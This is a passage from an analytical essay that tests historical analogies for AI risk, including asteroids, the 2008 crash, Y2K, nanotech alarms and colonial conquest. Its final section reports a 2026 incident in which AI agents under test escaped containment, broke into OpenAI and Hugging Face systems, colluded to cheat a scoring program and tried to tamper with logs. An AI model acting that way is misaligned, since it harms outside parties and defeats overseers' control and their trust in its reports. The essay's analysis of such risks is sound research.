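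Funding came more slowly. In 2000, the Los Angeles Times article *Sometimes the Sky Does Fall* reported that NASA was years behind because it spent only $2 million a year on the search. Morrison (2002), in *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids*, told Congress that each person's annual risk of dying in an impact was about one in a million. In a world of 6 billion people, that averages about 6,000 deaths a year, though in almost every year nobody dies. At $2 million a year, NASA was spending roughly $330 per expected death, far less than governments spend on road safety.

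NASA reached its goal around 2011. In 2005 Congress had also told it to find 90 per cent of asteroids wider than 140 metres by 2020, and it missed that deadline by a wide margin. In 2009 the agency's head, Charles Bolden, told his senior managers that he was personally interested in protecting the planet, according to *NEO News 051010 Academy Report on NEO* (2010). On 26 September 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, a moon about 160 metres wide that orbits an asteroid. The collision shortened the moon's orbit of almost 12 hours by about half an hour, over 20 times the minimum NASA had set for success.

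GCRI concludes that policy-makers can learn to take seriously even a risk with a high giggle factor. The history supports this, but the change took about four decades, and that delay was acceptable only because no large asteroid hit in the meantime. The lesson is less useful for AI than it was when Rees placed Vinge on the visionary fringe, because heads of government now discuss superintelligence at summits and ridicule is no longer the main obstacle.

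The remaining obstacles did not arise with asteroids. Astronomers can calculate the danger of an impact and catalogue the asteroids that might cause one, but nobody can draw up a similar catalogue of future AI systems. Chapman puts the chance of an impact by an asteroid wider than a kilometre at about 1 in 1,000 per century. Morrison explained that the true risk isn't even a matter of chance, because each asteroid either is or isn't on course to hit the Earth. If astronomers find 90 per cent of the large asteroids and see that none is on course to hit, they have ruled out about 90 per cent of the danger from large asteroids.

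Asteroid deflection also threatened no industry's profits. The only groups with a stake in the issue wanted more done, since astronomers wanted telescopes and weapons laboratories wanted projects. Some of them overstated the danger. Chapman recalls that a colleague of Teller's produced a flawed analysis of small objects that in fact burn up harmlessly in the air. People who work on AI safety have a similar interest in being believed, but a far richer industry has an interest in continuing to develop AI.

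Carl Sagan feared that a defence against asteroids might be more dangerous than the asteroids, because anyone who could push one away from the Earth could also push one towards it. A reliable way to control a superintelligence has the same drawback, since it would help a small group impose its values on everyone, a scenario described in Bostrom's 2002 paper.

Asteroids are the clearest example of a principle that Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, thinks well-qualified commentators on AI neglect. The worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. This principle is a good answer to somebody who dismisses superintelligence merely because it seems improbable, but how much to spend on a risk still depends on its probability.

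### A crash that hurt the powerful

Climate change harms mostly poor people, so the slow response to it might only show that politicians neglect other people's problems. The crash of 2008 interested MIRI because it also hurt people with power. MIRI's argument in 2013 went roughly as follows:

1. The crash harmed most businesses and workers, including many people in positions of power.
2. Those people still failed to recognise the danger, coordinate and prevent it.
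3. They failed partly through overconfidence, neglect of tail risk, and a tendency to leave a problem to somebody else.
4. Policy-makers could fail with AGI for the same reasons.

Sinick called this "a small but significant challenge" to the view that policy-makers will succeed. His main example of overconfidence is the treatment of Brooksley Born, an American financial regulator. In 1998 banks were privately trading huge amounts of derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as the price of a bond. Born proposed to look into regulating them, but senior officials, including Lawrence Summers of the Treasury, opposed her. In 2000 Congress exempted most of these contracts from regulation, and some of them were central to the 2008 crash.

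MIRI also noticed that no agency was responsible for some risks, so each could treat them as someone else's job. It thought people who believed AI might well kill them would not leave the problem to others in this way. Those who thought the risk small might agree that somebody should deal with it and still do nothing.

The inquiry was shallow and relied on one book, by the economist Alan Blinder, a former vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve. Blinder lists seven causes, including inflated house prices, heavy borrowing, lax regulation and pay schemes that rewarded gambling. A commenter on MIRI's Less Wrong post cited research attributing the crisis mainly to a widespread belief that house prices would keep rising. If that is right, the lesson for AI may be worse, because better rules and incentives do little about a mistake that nearly everyone makes.

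It is also doubtful that the crash much threatened the people who could have prevented it. Between 2000 and 2008, the top five executives at each of two banks that collapsed, Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, together took out about $2.4 billion in bonuses and share sales. They lost a great deal in the end but stayed rich. Another reader pointed out that people were making money during the boom and did not want it to stop, and that the boom drew in technically skilled people who might otherwise have worked on reducing the risk. Both are plainly true of AI as well.

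The other main objection is that financial crises recur, whereas superintelligence has no precedent. Governments had centuries of experience with crashes and still missed this one, which seems to strengthen MIRI's case, but that experience had also taught them that they could survive a crash. Alan Greenspan, who ran the American central bank until 2006, argued that it was better to clean up after a bubble than to try to burst it. That policy turned out badly in 2008, but it was a reasonable kind of risk to take with a recoverable loss. Officials who took it might be more careful about a danger they could not recover from, so the crash is weaker evidence about superintelligence than about survivable AI accidents.

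Studying the 2008 crash on its own also leaves out the crises that officials prevented. In 1998 the Federal Reserve persuaded 14 banks to rescue Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund whose collapse might have brought down other firms. Few people remember the rescue, and nobody can be sure what would have happened without it.

### The year 2000 problem

The same doubt applies to the year 2000 computer problem. To save memory, programmers had for decades stored years as two digits, so many computers would read 2000 as 1900. Experts warned of failures in banks, power stations and air traffic control. Governments and companies spent roughly $300 billion or more on repairs, and on 1 January 2000 very little went wrong. One of the more serious failures was at a laboratory in Sheffield, England, where a computer miscalculated the ages of more than 150 pregnant women and gave them wrong estimates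 of their risk of having a child with Down's syndrome.

Many people concluded that the Y2K danger had been a hoax, which angered programmers who had spent years on the repairs. The quiet new year is consistent with both a hoax and successful repairs. Suppose that an observer in 1999 thought there was a 50 per cent chance that the problem was serious, and a 95 per cent chance that the repairs would prevent a disaster if it was. After a new year without a disaster, the observer should still think there was about a 49 per cent chance that the problem had been serious. If nobody had repaired anything, and a serious problem would have caused a disaster nine times out of ten, that chance would have fallen to about 9 per cent.

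Better evidence comes from countries that took fewer precautions. Sceptics point out that Italy, Russia and South Korea spent much less on the Y2K bug than the United States or Britain and had hardly any more trouble. This suggests that some of the money was wasted, although those countries also depended less on old software and benefited from repairs that international suppliers had already made. But programmers who set the clocks forward on unrepaired machines could watch some of them fail, so the fault was real, though it is unclear how much damage it would have done before somebody fixed it.

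Scientists can judge the Montreal Protocol more confidently than the year 2000 repairs, because they can measure chlorine in the stratosphere and calculate what more of it would have done. A safeguard on an AI system is closer to the year 2000 repairs. If researchers can contain the system, a good way to find out whether the safeguard matters is to switch it off in a sealed test and see whether the system misbehaves. They could not safely do this with a superintelligence, and they would have no world without the safeguard to compare with this one.

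This uncertainty makes prevention unrewarding for politicians. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters reward the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparation, even though each dollar of preparation saved about $15 of later damage. A government that paid for strict AI safeguards and then had ten years without a disaster would probably face demands to remove them, and it could not prove that the safeguards had done anything.

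## Ordinary technologies, false alarms and more capable rivals

Writers who compare AI to climate change, nuclear weapons or asteroids treat it as another possible global danger. Some sceptics reject these comparisons because they think AI is an ordinary technology, like electricity, and that the warnings about it will turn out to be false alarms, as many earlier warnings did. Some pessimists also find the comparisons misleading. They think a superintelligence would be more like a rival species or an invading army than a weapon because, unlike a bomb, it could make plans.

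### Electric motors in steam-age factories

The best-known sceptical case is *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. Their "normal" technologies include transformative ones such as electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform society too, but over decades, and think people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

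Their main example comes from the economic historian Paul David. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, electric motors hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners had often just put a large motor where the steam engine had been. The big gains came after they redesigned whole factories around production lines, trained workers differently and gave them more freedom. The argument from this history goes roughly as follows:

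1. A general-purpose technology changes society only when people build products with it and organisations change how they work.
2. Those changes depend on habits, training, law and safety testing, and for electricity and computers they took decades.
3. AI depends on the same changes.
4. So the effects of AI will also take decades, and institutions will have time to adapt.

There is good evidence for the third premise. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because letting them learn from crashes would have been unsafe. A program that hospitals used to detect sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it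 was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

The forecast about jobs has held up fairly well so far. In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about safety, accepted that American growth was still average, unemployment was below 5 per cent, and employment was rising even in some jobs that had seemed easy to automate.

However, the first premise fails for some kinds of harm. In the newsletter named after their essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged the same month that an attacker who uses AI doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt it. An AI system that escaped its makers wouldn't have to wait either. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects more generally that gradual effects would not show that AI belongs in the same class as earlier inventions. That is right, so the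 history of electricity can't settle the question of control.

### Why they expect people to stay in charge

Narayanan and Kapoor also think organisations will trust an AI system with important decisions only after it has proved reliable at less important ones. A robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would switch it off and redesign it. They therefore expect a machine that followed instructions as literally as the one in Bostrom's paperclip example to fail long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

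A machine might also behave well only until it had enough power to stop pretending. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models already show some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem. Developers can look inside a system, limit its access, and use other AI systems to detect deception. These are real advantages, but they help less against a system that understands the methods of inspection better than its developers do.

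They also expect regulation to deal with companies that cut corners, as it did with American steamboats, mines and meatpackers, which neglected safety until the law held them responsible for the results. Governments raced to build nuclear weapons but not unsafe nuclear power stations, because a country that builds an unsafe power station suffers most of the damage itself. These are sensible precedents for ordinary accidents. But Congress regulated steamboats only after many boilers had exploded. Lawmakers learned from the passengers' deaths what to require, and nobody could learn that way from an accident that left no survivors.

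Narayanan and Kapoor call a catastrophe from misaligned AI a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that research could show this. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then removed most of the doubt. The comparison is helpful, but a speculative risk isn't necessarily small, since those measurements could have shown that YR4 was going to hit. Astronomers also had seven years to look, whereas the first conclusive evidence about AI might be the disaster itself.

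"AI as Normal Technology" makes the testable prediction that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion doesn't cover the simpler method of appealing to people's interests. Good's imaginary machine of 1970 kept its operators loyal by recommending that they be well paid.

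An August 2026 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor reports, from two case studies, that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. This is a reason to doubt that an intelligence explosion has begun, but it is weak evidence about the next few years because the sample is so small and the systems are changing quickly.

### The famines that did not come

Sceptics also make the simpler argument that experts have wrongly predicted catastrophes before. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the American biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. Famines killed perhaps a few million people in that decade, in places such as Bangladesh and Cambodia. The world's population has more than doubled since 1968, and a much smaller share of it goes hungry.

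Ehrlich underestimated plant breeders. The American Norman Borlaug had been developing high-yielding wheat in Mexico since the 1940s, and India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. Fear of overpopulation also did harm by helping to justify a campaign in which the Indian government sterilised about 8 million people in a single year, 1976–77, many of them under pressure.

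Self-replicating nanotechnology is the other common example. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler warned that tiny machines that copied themselves might escape and consume the living world, a scenario known as "grey goo". The Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley later argued that such machines were physically impossible. In 2004 Drexler wrote that manufacturers would never need to build anything that could get out of control. Nobody has built such a machine, and the danger, which Bostrom put first in 2002, now gets little attention.

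Ehrlich's forecast failed by the date he set. Drexler warned about what would happen if people built self-copying nanomachines, so events haven't refuted him, though anyone who expected the machines soon was mistaken. In 2002 superintelligence looked about as remote as grey goo. Since then engineers have made much more progress towards capable AI than towards self-copying nanomachines, where they have made little. That is a good reason not to assume that the warnings about superintelligence and grey goo will turn out the same way.

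### Who counts the alarms

People who defend warnings about AI often reply that survivors can only look back on dangers they survived. This is true of extinction but not of the famine Ehrlich predicted, because a famine that killed 300 million people would have left billions of witnesses. The fact that nobody remembers one is good evidence that he was wrong.

A better reply is that some alarms were right. In 1925 Alice Hamilton, an American expert on industrial poisons, argued against putting lead in petrol. Companies still sold leaded petrol for most of the century, and it damaged the brains of millions of children. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in 1945 that careless use of the drug would breed resistant germs, and it did.

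How often alarms are false depends heavily on who is counting. In 2007 Steffen Foss Hansen and colleagues examined 88 cases that critics had called false alarms about health or the environment. They accepted only four as false alarms, meaning that regulators had acted against a danger that wasn't real. This suggests that critics use the label too freely, but the researchers also excluded alarms that regulators had never acted on and others for which the evidence was still unsettled. A sceptic who counted alarming best-sellers instead would probably find that most were wrong.

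Even a reliable base rate would only be a starting point. If 1 alarm in 20 proves right, and a piece of evidence is four times as likely to turn up when the danger is real as when it is not, finding that evidence raises the chance that the alarm is right from 5 per cent to about 17 per cent. The details of the particular case soon matter more than the record of past false alarms.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation for AI because they think there is no useful reference class for its risks. If they are right, neither sceptics citing old false alarms nor pessimists citing old disasters can show how high the risk is. They do use past technologies as a reference class when they predict how fast AI will spread. They can fairly answer that there are many past cases of technologies spreading, but none of people losing control of a machine cleverer than themselves.

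### The gorilla problem

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard textbook on AI, gave the pessimists' comparison its best-known form in *Human Compatible* (2019). He called it the gorilla problem. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Gorillas are stronger than people, but their survival depends on what people decide to do.
2. This is because people are more intelligent.
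3. People may build machines that are more intelligent than themselves.
4. So humanity's survival may come to depend on what those machines do.

The first premise is true, and it holds even when people are kind. In the early 1980s only about 250 mountain gorillas lived in the Virunga mountains of central Africa. Conservationists protected them, and the world total now exceeds 1,000. The gorillas had very little influence on the decision to protect them. Much of the damage had come from farmers who wanted land, and people had not set out to destroy the gorillas.

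Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the second premise. They argue that humans have barely changed biologically since they lived by hunting, so their vastly greater power today comes from knowledge and tools rather than raw intelligence, and that AI is another tool that makes people stronger. This fairly corrects pictures that rank mice, people and machines on a single scale. But gorillas would not have accumulated the same knowledge however long they had, and a machine could start from everything people have already written down.

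Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will be more capable than people who have AI to help them. Gorillas had no such help against humans. They admit that chess is an exception, because a human partner can do little better than play the computer's move, but they expect few other tasks to be like it. If military planning or AI research turned out to be like chess, people would have to defer to the AI or lose to someone who did. The help is also useful only if the AI gives it honestly.

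Russell's comparison has a larger gap. People displaced gorillas because they wanted land, food and timber. The argument addresses what a more intelligent machine might be able to do, but it needs another premise to explain why the machine would want anything that people need.

### A few hundred Spaniards

Colonial conquest seems to fill part of that gap, because it shows how a small group with strong aims can defeat a large society. The economist James Miller uses it in *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, which he wrote with extensive help from AI. His argument is roughly this:

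1. Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro each conquered an empire of millions with a few hundred soldiers.
2. They did it with modest advantages in weapons, information, coordination and ruthlessness.
3. A superintelligence would have much larger advantages in planning and coordination.
4. So it could take control of human society even if it started with few resources.

The second premise leaves out much that Miller himself mentions. Cortés had tens of thousands of local allies, above all the Tlaxcalans, who hated Aztec rule. In June 1520 the Aztecs drove him out of their capital and killed hundreds of his men. Smallpox then spread through the city, and Cortés captured it the next year. When Pizarro arrived in Peru in 1532, disease had already weakened the Inca empire and a civil war had divided it. The Spaniards' own advantages mattered, but they might well have lost without local allies,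 disease and the Inca civil war.

These facts make conquest look less like the result of superior intelligence, but no more reassuring. Modern societies are also divided, and a machine could seek allies among people who profit from it or depend on it. Miller points out that when OpenAI tried to retire its model GPT-4o, devoted users protested without the model having to organise them, and the company brought it back.

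Invaders have also often failed. Norse settlers abandoned North America about a thousand years ago, the Mapuche of southern Chile held off Spain for centuries, and Ethiopia defeated an Italian army in 1896. Even where invaders won, most conquered peoples survived, though often with terrible losses. Conquest is therefore better evidence that humanity could lose control than that it would die out.

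### Miller's thirteen risks

Conquest illustrates only the first of the thirteen risks Miller lists. He matches each risk to several precedents, many of which don't involve a rival.

| Risk from superintelligence | One of Miller's precedents | Could it happen if AI were only a tool? |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger party takes over | Pizarro's conquest of the Incas | No |
| Almost any goal leads to a search for power | Revolutionaries who seize the police and the press first | No |
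| Hired power turns on its employer | The Mamluks, slave soldiers who took over Egypt | No |
| The system satisfies a measure and misses its purpose | Melamine in Chinese milk, added to pass a protein test | Yes |
| Events move too fast for people to step in | The trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in 45 minutes | Yes |
| Manipulation changes what people value | Facebook's promotion of hatred in Myanmar | Yes |
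| Competition punishes caution | Doping in sport | Yes |
| A profitable system depends on suffering | Slavery on Caribbean sugar plantations | Yes |
| Outsiders bear the costs | Overuse of antibiotics | Yes |
| Leaders knowingly gamble on disaster | Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor | Yes |
| Testing rewards deception | Volkswagen's software for cheating emissions tests | Partly |
| A system becomes too important to switch off | Banks that were "too big to fail" | Yes |
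| A creation drifts from its founders' aims | Harvard, founded to train Puritan ministers | Partly |

Miller doesn't make the judgements in the last column, and some of them are debatable. The row on suffering, for instance, assumes that a company could run conscious software for profit. But about eight of the thirteen risks seem possible even if AI never has aims of its own. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept most of those eight, and they already worry about several, such as social media companies that neglect safety to keep up with rivals.

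Readers of the essay made two good criticisms. One noted that Miller leaves out successful defences. Bodies usually fight off parasites, and most governments are not controlled by their own guards, so a list of failures proves little unless the defences would also fail against AI. Another reader found that Miller's example of Soviet factories meeting a weight target by making a few gigantic, useless nails is a legend, which seems to come from a 1954 cartoon in the satirical magazine *Krokodil*.

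A true story from the Soviet Union is a better example. In 1959 Alexei Larionov, the party chief of the Ryazan region, promised to triple the region's meat deliveries in a year. He did it by having most of its cattle slaughtered, including dairy cows and breeding stock, and production collapsed the next year.

### Tame foxes and slave soldiers

The main objection to both the gorilla and conquest analogies is that people make AI systems. Evolution gave humans their appetites, and the Spaniards were already greedy when they reached Mexico, but engineers train AI systems and choose which ones to keep. Butler's evolutionary argument faced the same objection, with breeders in the role of engineers.

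Breeders, however, also get traits they didn't select for. In an experiment that began in Siberia in 1959, Dmitry Belyaev bred foxes purely for tameness, and some of their descendants also had floppy ears and patchy coats. Miller thinks that training an AI system to be helpful could strengthen flattery or concealment in the same way. The foxes are weaker evidence than they used to seem, because their ancestors came from Canadian fur farms where some of these traits already existed. But the general point doesn't depend on foxes, because developers reward behaviour they can see, and more than one set of aims can produce the same behaviour.

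Miller's examples of hired soldiers answer the objection more directly, because employers chose these soldiers and often trained them from childhood. The Ottoman sultans took boys from Christian families, raised them in barracks, and cut their ties to everyone outside the court. These soldiers, the Janissaries, were loyal for generations. Later they killed one reforming sultan and blocked another's reforms, and Mahmud II destroyed the corps in 1826. Their training had failed to remove ordinary human desires for money and status. A machine might have no such desires, or its training might give it others that nobody intended.

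So the sceptics and the pessimists disagree mainly about whether AI systems act as tools or as agents with aims of their own. A navigation app has an aim in a limited sense, since it looks for the fastest route, but it stops when the driver closes it. The important cases are systems that pursue a goal by means their makers have forbidden, or keep pursuing it when their makers want them to stop.

### The July attack on Hugging Face

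In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit security flaws, and had reduced their safeguards for the tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, communicated through unauthorised channels, and broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and Hugging Face's. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without naming OpenAI, and said that an autonomous AI agent system had driven the attack "end to end" (quoted in Hendrix, *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance*, 2026).

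*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study risks from AI, found when they investigated how the agents had behaved. About 1,200 agents were working in environments that were supposed to be separate. Within four hours they developed a way to cheat on the whole test, and they then worked together for days to make the scoring program accept it, partly by trying to tamper with logs. At least one agent took no part and wrote that the activity was malicious.

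If the agents are seen as tools, they were doing the job OpenAI had given them. It had asked them to break into things, weakened their safeguards and rewarded a high score. Fortune (2026) reports that they were looking for the test's answers, and that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". WeLiveSecurity, a security company's blog, blames people who failed to control the agents and disputes that the attack was too fast to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also missed several warning signs. Better isolation and more attentive staff might have prevented the episode.

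*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), a commentary from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, puts this reading in its title. The sociologist Charles Perrow popularised the term in *Normal Accidents* (1984), using it for failures that are bound to happen now and then in complicated systems whose parts quickly affect one another. He thought that some technologies with catastrophic potential, including nuclear power, should be abandoned because careful operators could not make them safe enough.

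The agent reading rests on the fact that nobody told the agents to cooperate, leave their test environments or attack another company. They pursued a goal for days by means that OpenAI had tried to rule out. OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security, according to CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026). Anthropic has reported similar incidents, in which agents escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks, and METR has documented dozens more across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder.

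The published facts fit both readings, partly because "aims of their own" is ambiguous. The reports don't show that the agents wanted anything beyond success on the test, such as survival or power for its own sake. If agency requires lasting desires like a conquistador's, these systems were not agents. But in July they pursued an assigned goal resourcefully and treated their makers' controls as obstacles, which is all that Wiener's warning and Bostrom's paperclip machine require.

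The attack also counts against two of Narayanan and Kapoor's specific claims. They expected the main risks to come from the use of AI rather than its development, but OpenAI had never released the model chiefly responsible. They also expected misbehaviour in a minor task to lead to immediate shutdown and redesign, but the behaviour behind the attack had appeared more than two months earlier. The attack is still consistent with their broader view, because people stopped the agents, the damage was limited, and the companies paused some of their work afterwards. A much more capable system might have been harder to stop, but the July attack can't show whether it would have been.

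Better evidence would have to come from studying why the agents behaved as they did. METR wants companies to log such incidents and investigate the "motives" behind the worst ones, by which it means how training and circumstances produced the behaviour. It would prefer outside researchers to lead these investigations. Its own inquiry with Redwood covered only 7 to 13 July, a period that OpenAI chose and that began long after the first signs of trouble. Investigators could also repeat the test in a sealed environment and announce halfway through that the score no longer counts. Agents that stopped at once would look more like tools than agents that carried on, although some might carry on only because they did not believe the announcement.

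Narayanan and Kapoor list measures governments could take now that would help on either view, including compulsory incident reports, early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. The two views conflict over whether companies should release powerful models for anyone to download. If AI is an ordinary tool, wide access helps defenders and keeps a few companies from becoming too powerful. But a company can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, so release is riskier if AI can become an uncontrollable agent.
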